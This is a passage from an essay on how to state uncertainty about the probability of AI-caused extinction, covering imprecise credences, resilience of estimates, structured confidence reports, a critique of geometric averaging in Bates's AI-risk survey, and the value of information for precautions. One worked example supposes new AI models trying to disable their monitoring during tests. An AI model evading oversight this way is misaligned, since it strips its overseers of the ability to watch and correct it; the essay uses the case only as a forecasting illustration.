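A range from 0 to 100% has a more serious problem, because ordinary evidence can't narrow it. Suppose a warning sign is three times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Seeing that sign would move a range of 2% to 15% up to 5.8% to 34.6%. But a range from 0 to 100% would stay the same, because 0 and 100% don't move and the other values still cover everything in between. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, rejects such ranges partly because they prevent people from learning. A critic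 who says that nobody has any idea at all about p(doom), and means the full range from 0 to 100%, would have to remain just as undecided after an AI disaster.

### Where the range stops

A range also has exact endpoints. "2% to 15%" includes 15% and excludes 15.1%, a distinction at least as fine as the one between 15% and 16%. If the evidence is too poor to support one exact number, it is unclear how it can support two exact endpoints.

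*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni 2025) defends imprecise credences to an effective altruist audience. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of a range are arbitrary and that people don't have sets of exact probabilities in their heads, but argues that no formal model perfectly captures the vagueness of our beliefs and that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. Rinard similarly conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific.

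How much the endpoints matter depends on the decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 5%, it makes no difference whether the range is 2% to 15% or 3% to 14%. If the threshold is 14.5%, lowering the upper end from 15% to 14% puts the whole range below the threshold, so the precaution is not worthwhile.

DiGiovanni's main example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. A pause might give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It might also come too early to help, or bind only the careful developers. Even after long thought, someone might be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to help than to harm, less likely, or equally likely.

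Someone who has suspended judgment differs from someone with a shaky credence of exactly 50%. About 34,000 people have signed an open letter calling for a pause. If that number rose to 40,000, and you gave the signatures a little weight as evidence, a credence of exactly 50% would move slightly above 50%. DiGiovanni argues that someone who had suspended judgment could still have no view either way. Each committee member would move a little towards the pause, but they would still disagree about whether it would help.

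DiGiovanni favours a rule called maximality, under which you should prefer one action to another only if every committee member expects it to do better. When members disagree, you can choose for other reasons, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences. With a range of 2% to 15% and a threshold of 5%, maximality permits a minister to adopt or reject the precaution. That may accurately reflect the evidence, but it doesn't help the minister decide in exactly the cases where people with different p(doom)s disagree.

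Ranges are also harder to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016) draws on a theorem that no scoring rule can reward honest ranges the way the Brier score rewards honest percentages. This matters little for extinction, which nobody could score usefully anyway, but it would make forecasts of earlier warning events harder to check. Critics who complain that nothing can correct a p(doom) should count this against ranges.

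### One figure and how far it might move

People who prefer single probabilities can answer Joyce without a range. They can give 50% for both coins and add that the figure is more resilient for the coin that has been tossed a hundred times.

Keynes described the underlying idea in 1921. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion". He called this an increase in the weight of the argument.

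In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (first posted in 2020), Lewis (2023) proposes reporting an estimate along with its resilience, meaning how little you expect it to change with more work. Suppose your best guess is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. If you say 10% to sound less exact, you reduce the estimate by a sixth and carry the error into every calculation that uses it. Lewis suggests saying 12% and adding that another five hours of work would probably move it by six percentage points, or that you are 95% sure the median superforecaster's estimate would be between 0 and 45%.

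Other people can check statements like these. You can do the five hours of work and see how far your estimate moved, or somebody can ask the superforecasters. A p(doom) reported this way would come with at least one claim that resolves, even though the main forecast can't usefully be scored.

Lewis goes too far in claiming that rounding should never improve accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, rounding often improved the accuracy of ordinary forecasters' lowest figures, which tended to be overconfident. But this is a reason to correct overconfidence, and a forecaster who knows about it can do that without rounding.

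A single figure doesn't show how much evidence supports it. For example, Clara and David study a series of new AI models, and each gives an 8.5% chance that the next one will try to disable its monitoring during a test, but Clara has seen very little evidence and David has seen a lot. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown rate with a beta distribution, whose two numbers work roughly like counts of the bad and good results seen so far. The forecast is the first number divided by their sum.

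| | Clara | David |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the rate | Beta(1.7, 18.3) | Beta(85, 915) |
| Forecast now | 1.7/20 = 8.5% | 85/1,000 = 8.5% |
| After one bad result | 2.7/21 = 12.9% | 86/1,001 = 8.6% |
| After one good result | 1.7/21 = 8.1% | 85/1,001 = 8.5% |

Clara can express this without a range by saying "8.5%, but one bad result would take me to about 13%". If she rounded to "about 10%", her listeners would learn less, and David might round to the same figure.

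Extinction can't happen repeatedly, so there are no earlier results to count. To show how firm an estimate is, a speaker has to name the evidence that would change it. Anna, the invented forecaster who put extinction at 15%, said how far a warning event by 2030 would move her estimate. Listeners also learn from this what she thinks the danger depends on.

A resilient credence isn't necessarily a good one, because a dogmatist's figures hardly move either. In the eight-week study, the sceptics' and the worried forecasters' estimates both held fairly steady, yet they ended more than a hundredfold apart. Lewis's comparison with superforecasters offers some protection against stubbornness, since it involves considering other people's judgment, but it can't reveal an error that the superforecasters share.

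DiGiovanni also distinguishes an imprecise credence from a precise one with low resilience. Someone might study AI for years, find that no figure between 2% and 15% is better supported than the others, and expect to find the same after another ten years. If this person reported "8.5%, and I don't expect to change my mind", listeners would take them for someone like David. A range would describe the belief better. Clara, by contrast, has a best estimate and a good idea of how new evidence would change it.

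### What the confidence is about

"Low confidence" can mean that the evidence is poor, that experts disagree or that the speaker expects to change their mind. Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2018 that analysts report three dimensions of confidence separately: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how responsive the estimate is to new information. Anna's report might then read:

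- Estimate: 15% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100
- Reliability of evidence: laboratory tests of current models, plus arguments about systems nobody has built
- Range of reasonable opinion: 0.25% to 12% for the middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament
- Responsiveness: 60% if the warning event happens by 2030, 10% if it doesn't

The report shows that Anna is more worried than most of those experts and expects to learn something important by 2030, neither of which "15%, low confidence" would have conveyed. AI Impacts' *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* summarises research in which numeric statements of uncertainty made people less confident in a figure without reducing their trust in its source, so Anna may lose little by being this open.

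Published ranges can be just as ambiguous as "low confidence". In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This range forecasts AI capabilities, not catastrophe, and reports the spread of the authors' estimates. Each author may have a single, definite credence, so that one at 35% thinks the event less likely than not while another at 65% thinks it more likely than not. A person with an imprecise credence of 35–65% would have no opinion about whether the event was more likely than not.

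A range can reflect disagreement between authors or one person's indecision. When authors disagree, a reader can ask why one said 35% and another 65%, as Obama did when CIA officials gave him different probabilities that they had found bin Laden. Asking an undecided person to explain their range would only reveal which considerations they couldn't weigh against each other. The spread within one organisation may understate the range of reasonable opinion, since colleagues share information and often persuade each other.

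### An even split between 2% and 15%

Suppose you can't tell which of two advisers to believe. One says the chance of some disaster is 2% and the other says 15%, and you think each is equally likely to be right. Your own credence should be

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.5%

If you are unsure of the chance of disaster but your estimates average 8.5%, a ticket that pays $100 if the disaster happens is worth $8.50 to you, assuming you could collect. It is worth the same to someone who is certain that the chance is exactly 8.5%, because the value of a single bet depends only on the average.

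The spread matters when you can learn something or face the risk more than once. If the figures are yearly chances and the disaster happens in the first year, you should then think the 15% adviser 7.5 times as likely to be right as the other. Your estimate for the next year would rise to 13.5%, while someone certain of 8.5% would stay there. Even before the first year, your ten-year forecasts would differ, because the chance of at least one disaster is 59% at a known 8.5% a year but 49% with an even split between 2% and 15%.

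In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argues that people who study AI have neglected such spreads. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk about six steps that would together lead to a catastrophe, such as whether safe AI would be much harder to build than unsafe AI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds human-level AI.

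Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% of them were 50% or higher. A low answer at one step pulls the product down, and a high answer at another can't restore it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves it there. Bates concludes that the risk is probably low, though there is a small chance that it is terrifying.

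The essay's headline estimate is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the simulated results. But if the six answers are drawn independently, the ordinary average of their products should be close to the product of the average answers, which was 18.7%. The headline figure is therefore lower because it is a geometric mean, and taking account of uncertainty doesn't lower the average risk.

The geometric mean of the odds is the wrong average for a bet. For 2% and 15%, it gives a probability of 5.7%. Suppose you sell 1,000 tickets that pay $100 if they win, half with a 2% chance of winning and half with a 15% chance. On average, 10 of the first half and 75 of the second will win, so you will pay out $8,500. At $5.70 a ticket, you would collect only $5,700.

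Geometric averaging is easier to defend for combining several people's estimates of the same probability, because it gives one careless high answer less influence. Bates's data come from different people, but Bates describes the results as representing worlds we might be living in. If that description is right, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average across those worlds.

Mixing different people's answers also loses the connections between each person's own answers. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to make safe may also think a misbehaving AI will be easy to contain. Bates acknowledges that the method fails when the steps are correlated like this. When the same people estimated the overall chance directly, their average was 23.2%.

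Bates is more convincing in saying that an average can hide the most useful information. If the risk is either very low or very high, it may be worth paying a lot to find out which, and preparing a different plan for each case. Bates also doesn't treat 1.6% as negligible, and would hesitate to donate bone marrow to a stranger if donating carried that risk of death.

### When the figure changes a decision

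A precaution that costs c and removes a share r of the risk of a loss L saves p × r × L on average, where p is the chance of the loss. It is worth its cost when

p > c/(rL)

Suppose L is 100, in the same unit as the precaution's cost, and the precaution would halve the risk, so r is 0.5. If the precaution costs 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 × 100), or 1%. People who say 2% and 15% should then both support it, and so should someone whose credence is the whole range between them. If it costs 2.5, the threshold rises to 5%, and the people who say 2% and 15% disagree.

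The table applies this to someone evenly split between 2% and 15%. The last column shows how much their expected result would improve if they could learn for free, before deciding, which figure was right.

| Cost | Threshold | At 2% | At 15% | At 8.5% | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | act | act | act | 0 |
| 2.5 | 5% | don't act | act | act | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10% | don't act | act | don't act | 1.25 |
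| 10 | 20% | don't act | don't act | don't act | 0 |

In the second row, acting now saves 4.25 on average and costs 2.5, for a net gain of 1.75. If you could learn the risk first, you would act only if it was 15%, and gain 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. There is a 50% chance that the risk is 15%, so the average gain is 2.5, or 0.75 more than from acting now. Someone who is certain of 8.5% would also act, but would gain nothing by waiting for research. Two people can therefore give the same p(doom), agree on costs and benefits, and still reasonably disagree about whether to wait.

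The precaution may do less good if it is delayed. In this example, waiting for a definite answer is better only if the delay reduces the precaution's benefit by less than a fifth. No research on AI is likely to give a definite answer soon, since opponents in the eight-week study expected even the best questions to close only a small part of the gap between them. The table therefore gives an upper limit on the value of waiting, and the real value could be much lower.

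The threshold also depends on r and L, which may be harder to estimate than p. If the precaution in the second row removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, the threshold would rise from 5% to 50%, and neither 2% nor 15% would justify it. If it still removed half the risk but we judged the loss ten times as bad, perhaps because we gave more weight to future generations, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and either estimate would justify it. Someone who doesn't know whether a policy would remove 5% of the risk or half of it will learn more by studying the policy than by working out whether their p(doom) is 15% or 16%.
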